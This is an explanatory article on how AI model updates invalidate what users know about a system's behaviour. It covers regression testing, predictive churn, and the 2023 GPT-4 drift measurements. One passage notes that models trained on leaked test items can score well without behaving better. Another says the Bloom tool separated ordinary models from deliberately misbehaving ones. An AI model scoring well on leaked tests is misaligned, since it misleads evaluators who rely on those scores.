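# How model updates invalidate what is known about an AI system's behaviour, and how practitioners cope

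## What a behavioural hypothesis is and what an update does to it

Most people who rely on an AI system learn what it does by reading its responses to their inputs. They form general beliefs, such as that it handles refund requests well or loses track of long conversations, and use them to decide how to word their requests and which answers to check. But providers replace and adjust their systems, sometimes every few weeks and sometimes without announcing it. After each change, people's beliefs are based on observations of a system that may no longer be in use.

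In an invented example, an online furniture shop uses a language model to read customers' messages and enter the requested delivery date in a booking form. In April a British customer asks for delivery on 05/08, meaning 5 August, and the model books 8 May. A clerk spots the mistake, looks through more messages, and comes to believe that the model misreads dates written day first.

The shop rents the model from a provider. The clerk sees the inputs and outputs but not the weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model), the training data or the surrounding software, so the model is a *black-box system* to her. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a hidden procedure between input text and output text, which may contain several language models as well as steps before and after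 them. The clerk therefore cannot tell which component got the date wrong. She has a *behavioural hypothesis*, which is a testable general claim about what a system does on some kind of input, drawn from observed outputs. Her hypothesis concerns messages containing a day-first date. These form a *slice*, a subset of inputs that share a stated property. *Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for the subgroups on which practitioners check a model separately. An *update* is any change that can alter the outputs, whether or not the provider gives the system a new name.

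### How testers arrive at a hypothesis

Researchers call the clerk's activity *sensemaking*. The term owes much to the organisational theorist Karl Weick, and *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies his account to machine learning. In that account, people look for an explanation mostly when an expectation fails, and their understanding is never finished. With a black-box system, sensemaking means repeatedly collecting outputs, grouping them, and forming and testing hypotheses.

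*What Did My AI Learn?* (Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues) turned this into a framework for how data scientists come to understand a model, and introduced AIFinnity, a tool built on it. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues, 2025) lists the framework's four stages as instances and outputs, schemas, hypothesis and assessment. In the shop, the clerk might first collect messages together with the dates the model entered (instances and outputs). She then sorts them into groups, such as dates with the month spelled out, dates with slashes, and phrases like "next Tuesday" (schemas). The errors are among the dates with slashes, and most of the customers who wrote them are British, so she supposes that the model reads every such date the American way (hypothesis). To check, she writes test messages (assessment). The model reads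 25/08 correctly, presumably because there is no twenty-fifth month, and goes wrong only when the day is 12 or lower, so she narrows the hypothesis and tests again.

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, watched people do this with real systems. They call the opening stage "surprise", after the unexpected output that usually starts the process. One expert found that a sentiment classifier rated "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive. The expert hypothesised that the classifier would get any sentence with a cheerful first half and an unhappy second half wrong. Another noticed that sentences containing the word "too" tended to be classified as negative.

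Even before an update, such hypotheses often rest on few examples. In half-hour sessions, participants who looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot running on OpenAI's GPT-3 saved an average of about 20 failures each across five or six topics, or three or four per topic. One topic was called "Model cannot do Math". Hypotheses formed in ordinary use are likely to have little support too, because people who have found a plausible explanation are not inclined to keep looking for an accurate one, according to Kaur and colleagues.

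### What can change in an update

A new model under a new name is the most visible kind of update, but the clerk's dates could come out differently for several other reasons.

| What changes | What that involves | How it could affect a date |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | New training, either from scratch or as *fine-tuning* (further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data) | The new training data contain more British correspondence |
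| Architecture | The design of the network, which normally means new weights as well | The new network breaks "05/08" into different pieces |
| Instructions | The system prompt, a text that the model receives before the customer's message | A new line asks for dates in American format |
| Settings | For example the rule for choosing each next word from the likely candidates | The model settles on the less likely reading more often |
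| Serving software | Filters, hardware, or the rounding of weights to fewer digits to save money | A filter reformats the message before the model receives it |

The shop makes some of these changes itself, since businesses usually write part of the instructions. The provider makes the rest. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) divides the provider's changes by whether the name customers use to call a model still refers to the same model. In *version drift* it does, but the provider delivers the model with different filters, defaults or infrastructure. In *product drift* the provider puts another model behind the name or withdraws the model altogether. A customer who keeps calling the same name sees nothing in the response to show that either has happened.

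### Losing the evidence and being wrong

Suppose the provider updates the model. The clerk knows that the old version misread most of the ambiguous day-first dates she tried. To conclude that the new version will misread them too, she has to assume that it treats such dates as the old one did, because she has no observations of it. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem: past outputs are informative about a model only if the model is assumed to be stable, and the user of a closed system can seldom check that assumption.

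An update removes the warrant for every behavioural hypothesis, meaning the evidence that entitles someone to hold it, until somebody tests the hypothesis again. This is because all the hypotheses relied on the assumption that the system would keep behaving like the version that was tested. Losing warrant is easily confused with being false, but an update may leave nearly all the hypotheses true, and each has to be checked separately.

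In Facchini's own experiment, a bias persisted while the evidence for it expired. Models from five providers acted as a venture capital fund and decided whether to invest in a startup, and how much, with only the founder's name and university varying. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025 and repeated it in September and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in all. By the time of the repeat, the providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini used. The fourth was still available under its old name. Yet in all 16 runs, across old and new models, founders from elite universities received more money.

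In the model that kept its name, the bias still favoured elite graduates, but their advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of what it had been a year earlier. The same test had measured both the direction and the size of the bias on the same day, but only the finding about direction was still true. A vague hypothesis survives more updates than a precise one, and is less useful to anyone who needs a number. Learning which finding had survived required a complete second audit. A fund that relied on the 2025 result in the meantime was right about the direction only by luck. Regulation can build in the same risk, as in New York City, where Facchini notes that a bias audit of a hiring tool counts as evidence for up to a year.

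An update takes away the warrant for a finding about the old version, but the finding is still useful as a guess about where to look, because successive models from one provider tend to have similar training data and purposes. The clerk should still try day-first dates first on the new version. But how reliable the guess is depends on how alike the versions are in this particular respect, which she cannot see from outside. The age of the finding doesn't tell her either. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) states that "age is not an effect size": a successor may perform almost identically on one task and cross a practical threshold on another.

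An update does not weaken the evidence for claims about the past. It is still just as certain that the old version misread 05/08 in April, and that some language model has made this mistake. "Model cannot do Math" is still a reasonable note about the GPT-3 of early 2023, though nobody would rely on it for a current model.

### Why a small overall change can be a large local one

Providers and testers often sum up an update in a single figure, and it is tempting to read a small figure as permission to keep one's hypotheses. The relevant figure here is the *disagreement rate*, the share of inputs on which the old and new versions give different answers, right or wrong. The machine-learning literature calls it predictive churn. For an old version $A$, a new version $B$ and a set of inputs $S$, *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines it as

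$$C(A,B;S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathbb{1}[A(x)\neq B(x)],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. For a date in a form this is easy to apply. For free text the tester first needs a rule for when two differently worded answers count as the same.

Suppose the disagreement rate at the shop is 5%, and ambiguous day-first dates appear in 4% of messages. Out of 10,000 messages, 500 get a different answer after the update, and 400 belong to the clerk's slice. An update that leaves 95% of answers unchanged could therefore have changed all 400 answers her hypothesis is about, or none of them. In general, if the overall rate is $d$ and the slice makes up a share $s$ of the inputs, the rate inside the slice can be as high as $d/s$, capped at 100%. With $d$ at 5%, a slice holding half of all messages could have at most 10% of its answers changed. A low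 overall rate therefore limits how many of the answers covered by a broad hypothesis can change, but most useful hypotheses are narrow.

If changed answers were spread evenly across all inputs, only about 20 of the 400 would differ. There is some reason to doubt that they are. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that, for models trained on chemistry data, training one extra copy of a model was enough to rank inputs usefully by how likely their answers were to flip after retraining. This ranking could not work if the flips were random. Those models are small and specialised, so the result makes it plausible that changed answers also cluster in the shop's language model, but does not establish it.

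Accuracy is an even worse guide. Suppose the old version is right 90% of the time and the new one 91%. They may disagree on as little as 1% of inputs, if the new version only corrects some of the old one's errors, or as much as 19%, if it corrects all of them and makes new errors on another 9% of inputs. The upper limit follows from a general result in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) that disagreement between two classifiers can't exceed the sum of their error rates.

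Those fresh errors are *regressions*, things the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, or gets right less often. The word comes from software engineering, where a *regression test* is a stored check that developers rerun after each update to find them. For single inputs, researchers speak of negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) measures their rate only among the inputs that the old version got right:

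$$\mathrm{NFR}=\Pr[\text{new version wrong}\mid\text{old version right}].$$

In the 19% case the rate is 10%, because the new version fails on 9 of the 90 inputs the old version handled correctly, even though it is more accurate overall.

Counting regressions still misses some changes that matter to the clerk. Suppose she had dealt with the misread dates by adding a rule that swaps day and month in bookings from British customers. If the update fixes the misreading, her hypothesis becomes false and her rule starts turning correct dates into wrong ones. No test of the model shows a regression, because the model's answers have improved.

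A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions with no update in between, which complicates every comparison between versions. This *non-determinism* arises partly because many systems choose each next word with some randomness. Michaelov and colleagues point out that providers of closed models do not offer fully deterministic output, even where they let customers adjust the settings. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence of an update. If the old version gives different answers to 2% of messages when the clerk runs them twice, she cannot attribute all of a 5% difference between versions to the update. She can measure the old version's own variation only while that version is still available.

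Hypotheses are better stated as rates, and the rate determines how much retesting is needed. If the old version misread 60% of ambiguous dates, five correct readings in a row from the new version would be strong evidence of change, since an unchanged system would do that about 1% of the time. If the old version misread 10%, an unchanged system would get five in a row right 59% of the time, and it would take 29 correct readings in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Testing forty hypotheses about faults of that frequency would take 1,160 messages, and someone would have to know the correct answer to each.

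A new model can replace an old one within weeks. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The first of the four was Gemini 4 Argon, released on 30 September, according to Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026). Neon has now replaced Argon in the Gemini app, so people who used Argon there had 49 days to form, test and use their hypotheses about it.

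## A speech service that stopped reporting "um", and tools for retesting hypotheses

A speech-training company used Google's transcription service. Its product had to detect filler words such as "um", which Google's transcripts included until Google updated its model. The team then switched to Amazon's service. The company's chief technology officer described the case to Cabrera and colleagues in an interview for *Zeno*. Their one-sentence account doesn't include the date or how the team noticed the change.

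The team's hypothesis was that the service writes down filler words, and the update made it false. Google may well have considered the change an improvement, since few people who order a transcript of a meeting want every "um" in it. The usual measure of transcription quality can even reward it. Word error rate compares a transcript with a correct reference transcript and counts the words that are wrong ($S$), missing ($D$) or added ($I$), relative to the number of words in the reference ($N$):

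$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

Suppose a speaker says 100 words and four "um"s, and both versions of the service transcribe the 100 words correctly. If the reference transcript leaves out the fillers, the old version's four "um"s count as added words, so its error rate is 4%, and the new version's is zero. If the reference transcript includes them, the new version misses four words out of 104, or 3.8%, which is easy to overlook among other errors. In both cases, the overall error rate doesn't show that the service has become useless to one customer.

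Moving to Amazon's service brought the filler words back, but the team could no longer rely on anything it had learned about how Google's service handled accents or background noise. It could test again using a method the technology officer described, which was to record some audio in-house, run it through different services and compare the output. But Amazon can update its service too, and its customers have no more control over the timing than Google's do.

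### What practitioners do about updates

The technology officer was one of 18 people whom Cabrera and colleagues interviewed, for an hour each by video call. The interviews were semi-structured, with prepared questions and room to follow up on whatever came up. The researchers found the first participants through Reddit, LinkedIn, Discord and contacts at technology companies, and those participants suggested others. Most were data scientists or engineers, but the group also included a master's student, three chief technology officers and a chief executive. They worked in areas including chatbots, clothing retail, finance, ridesharing and epidemiology. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes, revised the themes after each interview, and stopped recruiting when the last few interviews added nothing new. This method is good for finding out what kinds of problem exist but poor for estimating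 how common they are, so the counts below describe only these 18 people.

All 18 practitioners update their models as they collect more data, design better architectures and learn about failures. Ten build sets of inputs with expected outputs to check how widespread a suspected failure is. They use different names for these sets, such as "golden test sets" and "regression tests". The chief technology officer of a voice-assistant company keeps one such set of sentences containing common typing errors, each paired with a valid output, and checks them before every release.

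None of the ten uses a standard framework, mainly because the existing tools did not fit their data or models, so they write their own scripts and web pages. The other eight do no such testing but would like to. One of them said "there's not a really easy to set up system to do that".

Because teams test irregularly and with different tools, their records of past behaviour are often scattered or lost. After an update, those records may be the only evidence left about the old version. If the new version misses "um" in 3 of 20 recordings, a team without records can't tell whether that is a regression or the service always missed a few.

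Much of what a company knows about its model never becomes a test. In 12 of the 18 teams, customer-service staff pass users' complaints on to engineers, who struggle to reproduce them because most are single incidents or vague descriptions. After an update, a complaint about the previous version may be impossible to reproduce. The voice-assistant company has an internal website where anyone can enter an input and the output they expect, and the team tests new models on these entries. A similar website at the furniture shop would let the clerk turn her complaint about 05/08 into a regression test without knowing how to program.

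But collecting tests can also slow a team down. A senior engineer working on a chatbot complained that the team's test set would grow so large that, with a limit of fewer than five failures, "it became super hard to make progress". Suppose each update has a 1% chance of breaking any given test, independently of the others. With 100 tests, an update has a better than 99% chance of causing fewer than five failures. With 500 tests the chance is about 44%, and with 1,000 it is about 3%, even though the updates are no worse. Limiting the share of failures instead would avoid this, but it would treat trivial and serious failures alike.

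### How Zeno turns a hypothesis into a stored test

Cabrera and colleagues designed Zeno in response to these interviews. It combines a set of Python functions, which an engineer writes once, with a visual interface for people who don't program. The speech-training company did not use it, but its hypothesis about "um" can illustrate the steps:

1. An engineer writes a function that sends recordings to the transcription service and returns the transcripts.
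2. The engineer writes a metric, a function that turns a group of outputs into one number. Here it would be the share of spoken "um"s that appear in the transcripts.
3. Another function computes a property that the data lack, such as the number of "um"s in each recording according to a human transcriber.
4. In the interface, a colleague filters the recordings to those with at least one "um" and saves the filter as a slice.
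5. The colleague adds the slice to a report and sets an expectation, for example that the metric stays above 90%. Cabrera and colleagues call this a behavioural unit test.
6. When a new model arrives, the engineer adds it to Zeno, which runs the same recordings through it. Its score appears in a new column beside those of earlier models, in red if it is below 90%.

Another kind of function makes altered copies of the inputs, for instance by adding noise to the recordings, so the team can run the same test under worse conditions.

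Zeno stores all outputs after the first run, which gives the team the record of past behaviour that many of the interviewees lacked. But if a provider changes a service without changing its name, Zeno would presumably keep displaying the stored transcripts unless the team entered the service as a new model.

Zeno also fits a straight line to each slice's scores across successive models and displays a warning arrow if the line slopes significantly downwards. This detects gradual decline better than sudden loss. If three versions reported 95% of "um"s and the fourth reported none, the slope would not be statistically significant by the usual standard ($p\approx 0.23$), because four points are too few. The 90% threshold would catch the loss immediately, and Zeno's separate warning for scores that vary a lot might too.

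### What the user studies tested

Cabrera and colleagues tried Zeno with four practitioners, each working on a model they had built or were auditing. Sessions lasted an hour and began with 15 to 30 minutes of questions about existing methods.

Two participants mainly confirmed what they already believed. One was developing a classifier of smartphone screenshots to help people with visual impairments, and suspected that it did worse on types of screen that were rare in the data. Filtering 10,000 screenshots by type confirmed this. The other had a model that detects which way a person is speaking, and confirmed on 11,520 recordings that it worked well at up to three metres but much worse at five.

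The other two participants discovered things they had not known. One, a researcher auditing a breast cancer detector with 80% accuracy, had previously relied only on overall figures. The researcher used a software library recommended by medical imaging researchers to measure dozens of image properties and add them to Zeno. The detector was significantly worse on images of dense tissue, which human radiologists also find harder. The fourth participant, who had no technical background, searched two million images made by the image generator Stable Diffusion and found that every image whose prompt contained "scientist" showed a man.

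These sessions provide decent evidence that Zeno helps people form and check hypotheses about one version of a model, but almost none about updates. All four participants worked with early-stage models for a short time, and Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly explore longer use. The features for comparing versions may work well, but the argument for them is based on their design.

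The user study of AIFinnity is a little closer to the situation after an update, because its participants had to choose between models. Cabrera and colleagues had built this earlier tool for models that work with both images and text, and based its workflow on the four stages of sensemaking. Ten data scientists used it to pick an image-captioning model while thinking aloud. The workflow matched how they reasoned, and they discovered and validated various behaviours. The match is weaker evidence for the framework than it sounds, since a tool that leads people through four stages will tend to make them think in those stages. Choosing among available models is also easier than judging a new version when the old one is gone.

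### What a stored test preserves

A stored test preserves the inputs, the scoring method and someone's judgement of what score is good enough, but it has to be rerun on each new version. Tests of refuted hypotheses are worth keeping too, because a later version may behave differently. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) compared how Anthropic's Claude models handle code that contains its own tests. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the doctests, which are short examples in a Python program's documentation that double as tests. Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. A developer who had deleted the check after Haiku 3.5 failed it would have missed the recovery.

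Even when several versions in a row behave the same way, the next may not. Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all left out the test functions in Rust code, but Opus 4.6 kept all 28. All four versions could write correct Rust, so a measure of coding ability alone would not have revealed the difference.

Stored tests cover only hypotheses that someone wrote down, and people seldom write down what has always worked. As long as every transcript contained the "um"s, the speech-training team had little reason to test for them. Users also adapt without noticing, for example by avoiding a phrasing that once confused the system. A later section describes other methods for finding changes that no test covers.

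The inputs can also lose their value. Anthropic says tests of a model's behaviour go out of date for two reasons. The tests can end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well on them without behaving better elsewhere. Models can also improve so much that a test no longer measures anything of interest. Recordings of "um" would probably stay useful for years, unlike a set of arithmetic puzzles written to show that "Model cannot do Math".

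### Rerunning tests automatically

Since 2023, developers have automated more of this work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of regression tests that runs whenever a company changes its model, its prompts, its document retrieval method, or a large part of the documents. The set is small and covers core tasks and past failures, which partly answers the chatbot engineer's complaint. The tests check for specific faults, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, and don't require the new wording to match the old. A company can only start a test in response to a change it knows about, so the speech-training company would also have needed scheduled tests. The proposal includes periodic comparisons too.

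*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents and evaluates a tool that generates such tests and reruns them. The tool uses metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If a classifier labels "Win a free iPhone now" as spam, it should do the same when "smartphone" replaces "iPhone". The tester therefore doesn't have to work out a correct answer for each altered input.

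Alteron starts from examples with known labels and applies rules that make changes such as inserting extra spaces, changing capital letters, simulating typing errors or adding a negation. It checks the altered examples, stores them in a fixed set and records the current model's answers. When a new version arrives, Alteron runs it on the same set. For examples whose originals both versions classify correctly, it compares how often each version responds correctly to the alteration. If this pass rate has dropped by more than a chosen amount, Alteron reports a regression and, for serious kinds, blocks the release.

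Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of a small text classifier, each derived from the one before. The first update retrained the model, the second trained a smaller model to imitate it, and the third stored the smaller model's weights with less precision. Using Alteron, they found 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 involved superficial changes to the input text, such as spaces, capitals and typing errors. The switch to a smaller model accounted for the most regressions, while the reduction in precision accounted for only one.

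In the most striking case, the classifier had to decide how the meanings of two sentences were related. Retraining raised its accuracy from 46% to 73%. But on the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share of decisions unaffected by extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. The old version's greater consistency did not necessarily make it better, since a classifier that gave every input the same label would pass all tests of this kind.

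The evaluation shows that Alteron can find regressions that don't show up in accuracy. It doesn't show how many Alteron misses, because nobody had an independent list of the regressions in these models. Seven of the eight people who tried reading its reports correctly identified the change that had blocked a release. The classifiers in the study choose from a few fixed labels, so applying the method to a chatbot would require another way to decide whether two answers agree.

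Comparing each version only with the last one accepted can also miss a gradual decline. If the limit is a drop of five points, four updates in a row can each lose four points without a warning, leaving the pass rate 16 points lower. A team can prevent this by also setting a fixed minimum, as in Zeno, or by comparing new results with those of a much older version.

### Generating new tests for each version

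Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, automatically generates new scenarios to test for a behaviour that a researcher describes. It then runs a model through them and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, report that the tool's scores correlate strongly with their own hand-labelled judgements, and that it reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. They published results for four behaviours on 16 models.

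This is encouraging, but deliberately altered models are likely to be easier to tell apart than two successive releases of the same product. Because Bloom uses language models to write scenarios and score responses, updating one of those models could also change the results, even if the model under test stayed the same.

New scenarios reduce the risk that a model has seen the test in training, but they make comparisons between versions less precise. Suppose a tester writes 100 scenarios for the old version and another 100 for the new one, and the unwanted behaviour occurs in 20 of the first set and 30 of the second. That difference could easily be chance ($p\approx 0.10$). Now suppose the tester uses the same 100 scenarios for both versions, and the new version misbehaves in the same 20 as the old one and in ten more. If chance alone had caused the changes, all ten would go in the same direction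 only about once in 500 times. This is much stronger evidence, but it requires the tester to have kept the old version's responses and to know that they don't vary much between runs. A team could reasonably keep a fixed set for comparisons and generate new scenarios to check that the fixed set is still informative.

### When the testing tool is withdrawn

The tools people use to store their tests can also be discontinued. Cabrera and colleagues archived Zeno's code on 5 October 2023, less than six months after presenting the paper, and no longer maintain it. They directed users to a successor, Zeno Hub, which its Carnegie Mellon University team presented as a platform for evaluating generative AI (CMU, 2023). The team recommended the version on its own servers, and anyone who wanted to run a private copy had to email them for some of the settings.

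OpenAI's hosted Evals service let developers store and run tests of their models' outputs. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled the service to shut down on 30 November 2026, so developers had to move their tests elsewhere. Moving a test can alter its results, for instance if the new tool scores answers differently. A developer who changes the testing tool and the model at the same time won't know which caused a new failure. It is safer to run the moved tests on the existing model first and confirm that the results match the old ones. Alteron avoids some dependence on hosted services by keeping its inputs and results in ordinary files, along with a digital fingerprint that reveals whether anyone has altered the test set.

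## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023: the first measurements of changed behaviour

In June 2023, OpenAI's customers could compare an old version of a model with its replacement while both were running. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced on 13 June that requests to "gpt-4", then the company's strongest model, would go to a new version from 27 June. Developers could still use the old one by requesting "gpt-4-0314", a *pinned version*, which is a dated model identifier that the provider says will always serve the same model. The cheaper GPT-3.5 changed on the same terms. OpenAI promoted the new versions mainly for function calling, in which a model answers with a structured request that another program can carry out, and mentioned no change in how they would answer ordinary questions.

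Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their first draft, from July 2023, covered four tasks, and a later one covered eight. They wanted to show that large changes can happen on simple tasks, so their results don't measure how much the models changed overall. An earlier project, ChatLog, tracked ChatGPT's scores on common benchmarks and found that most shifts were smaller than 5%.

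### Why 97.6% to 2.4% became 84% to 51%

Chen and colleagues asked 500 questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?", with an instruction to think step by step and then answer yes or no. The March version of GPT-4 answered 97.6% correctly and the June version 2.4%. The result made the news, and some headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounted.

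Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so always answering "yes" would score 100% and always answering "no" would score zero. They tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 classified almost all of them as prime, and the June version classified almost all of them as composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that the update had reversed the default guess.

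The primes came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), a study of how models justify their own mistakes. A model that wrongly calls a prime composite tends to invent factors for it, and a researcher can easily check those factors. A list of only primes suited that study, but it can't be used to measure whether a model can tell primes from other numbers.

In the later draft, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers chosen at random from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. The new headline figures are averages of the unchanged scores on the primes and the scores on the composites.

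| Numbers in the test | March GPT-4, correct | June GPT-4, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 random composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's 500 composites | Almost none | Almost all |

The June version called 987 of the 1,000 numbers composite, so its 51% is about what it would have scored by giving the same answer every time. The March version did better on the random composites than Narayanan and Kapoor's result would suggest. Their composites were harder because they excluded every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites in this range are that hard, and 67% are even or end in 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, for an overall score of 84%, the same as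 the March version's.

This match does not prove that the March version relied on last digits, but the published examples are consistent with that. The March version correctly rejected 16450 as even and 9175 as divisible by 5, but it called 4323 prime after wrongly stating that dividing by 3 leaves a remainder. So Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the first test couldn't distinguish a lost ability from a changed default, and scoring 84% on the second test took very little ability. But their statement that all the models were "equally awful" is too strong, because on ordinary numbers the March version could separate many composites from primes and the June version, given the same prompt, could not.

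### The part played by step-by-step prompting

The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning. The average response shrank from 638 characters to 3.9, about the length of "[No]". To measure how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the questions without the instruction to think step by step.

| Version | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
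| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% |

The two versions of GPT-4 were about nine points apart without the instruction and 33 points apart with it, so most of the March version's lead depended on its response to the instruction. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Its March version tended to answer "No" before reasoning, and kept that answer even when the reasoning reached the correct one. The June version usually reasoned first.

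Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the June version gave no written reasoning, but they did not think this changed the main issue, since the March version's reasoning was largely for show. It listed all the possible factors and then stated that none of them divided the number, without doing the divisions. They acknowledged that the line between performing a calculation and pretending to is unclear. Yet the instruction to think step by step raised the March version's accuracy by 24 points, so the written steps must have had some effect. The first step was often to check whether the number was even, which alone would identify more than half of random composites, though none of those in Narayanan and Kapoor's test.

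A second mathematical task in the later draft avoids the problem of a yes-or-no default. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 leads to 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 leads to 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers there were in short intervals, where the answer could be from zero to four. With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Without it, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version was no worse at answering immediately, but it now did so even when instructed to work step by step.

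### Behaviour and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor based their reply on a distinction between what a model can do (its capabilities) and what it does in response to a particular prompt (its behaviour). A model may have a capability that it does not display in response to a given prompt. In their account, a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, a first stage of training so expensive that developers never repeat it for the same model. Developers then fine-tune the model regularly and at much lower cost, which can bring out or suppress capabilities. An update like that of June 2023 could therefore change behaviour a great deal while leaving capabilities about the same.

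The programming test gives the clearest evidence for this. Chen and colleagues used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and asked for "the code only". They submitted each response unedited to the website's automatic judge, which accepted 52% from the March version and 10% from the June version. The June version had begun to put a line of formatting marks before and after its code. Chat windows use these to display code neatly, but the marks aren't valid Python, so the program wouldn't run.

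Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first draft hadn't evaluated whether the code itself was correct. In the later draft, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the code again. GPT-4's March version stayed at 52%, and its June version rose from 10% to 70%. GPT-3.5 had fallen from 22% to 2% between the two versions, but with the extra text removed it rose slightly, from 46% to 48%. The test had only 50 problems, so GPT-4's improvement from 26 correct programs to 35 could be chance ($p\approx 0.07$), but there is no sign of a decline.

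Format can also make an update look better than it is. Chen and colleagues tested an application, built with the LangChain framework, that searched Wikipedia to answer questions. With GPT-4, the application's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% after the update. In one of their examples, the March version had found the right answer, but the application discarded it because it wasn't in the expected format. Some of the improvement therefore came from better compatibility with the application rather than greater knowledge.

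They suspected that many of the changes happened because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. Their most dramatic figure for this is misleading. When they asked for "yes or no" in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, but the June version did use the brackets and failed because it began the answer with a capital letter. Compliance with three other simple instructions, such as adding a comma to each word, changed by no more than four points. But the June version had more trouble when a prompt combined two of these instructions, and in one case its score fell by 24 points.

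The update therefore made two claims about GPT-4's behaviour false: that it writes out its reasoning when the prompt tells it to think step by step, and that it returns only code when the prompt asks for that. Of the two claims about its capabilities, the claim that it can solve easy programming problems still held, and the claim that it can recognise primes had little support even before the update.

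It is much harder to show that a model has lost a capability than to show that its behaviour has changed. A few dozen responses are enough to show that a prompt that used to produce bare code now produces code with formatting marks. Showing that a model has lost an ability would require trying many other prompts and seeing them all fail. Chen and colleagues used two prompts to test whether the models could identify prime numbers. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability.

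The distinction matters less to someone whose product has stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted that people put a lot of work into finding prompts that suit their purposes, and that it is little comfort to learn the model could still do the job if asked differently. Knowing which kind of change has occurred still helps with the repair. A developer can remove formatting marks with a line or two of code, but a real loss of programming ability would require another model.

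Some of the changes were probably deliberate. In March GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion poll questions, but in June it answered less than a quarter, often saying that it had no personal opinions. It also answered only 5% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, down from 21%. OpenAI may well have seen GPT-4's reluctance to give opinions as an improvement, but a researcher using the model to simulate survey respondents would no longer have been able to do so.

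On 20 July, OpenAI added to its June announcement that most of its measurements had improved but performance on some tasks might have got worse. It recommended pinned versions to anyone who needed stability, and postponed the withdrawal of the March versions from September 2023 to June 2024 at the earliest.

### One task on five versions of GPT-3.5

Application developers need to know how an update will affect the prompt they already use. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) studied this for one task, deciding whether a text is toxic. They used five versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released between March 2022 and September 2023. Their two datasets were 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform, of which 41 were toxic, and 174 discussions between programmers on GitHub, of which 74 were toxic.

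The researchers wrote four prompts. The first gave a simple instruction followed by the text, and the second put the same instruction after the text. The third explained in detail what counts as toxic. The fourth added two labelled examples to the simple instruction.

Ma and colleagues treated every pair of an older and a newer version as a possible update, which gave ten updates and, with four prompts and two datasets, 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), and in 33 of those it fell by more than five points. The comparisons overlap, because each version appears in four pairs, and few customers would have skipped three versions at once. Accuracy fell in 16 of the 32 comparisons between successive releases, which are the updates a developer would have seen by accepting each new version as it came out and changing nothing else.

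Accuracy can be misleading on the Civil Comments data because 959 of the 1,000 comments were harmless. A program that called every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, better than any of the models. A fall in accuracy on this data mostly means that the new version flagged more harmless comments. But Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern with the F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly passing harmless comments.

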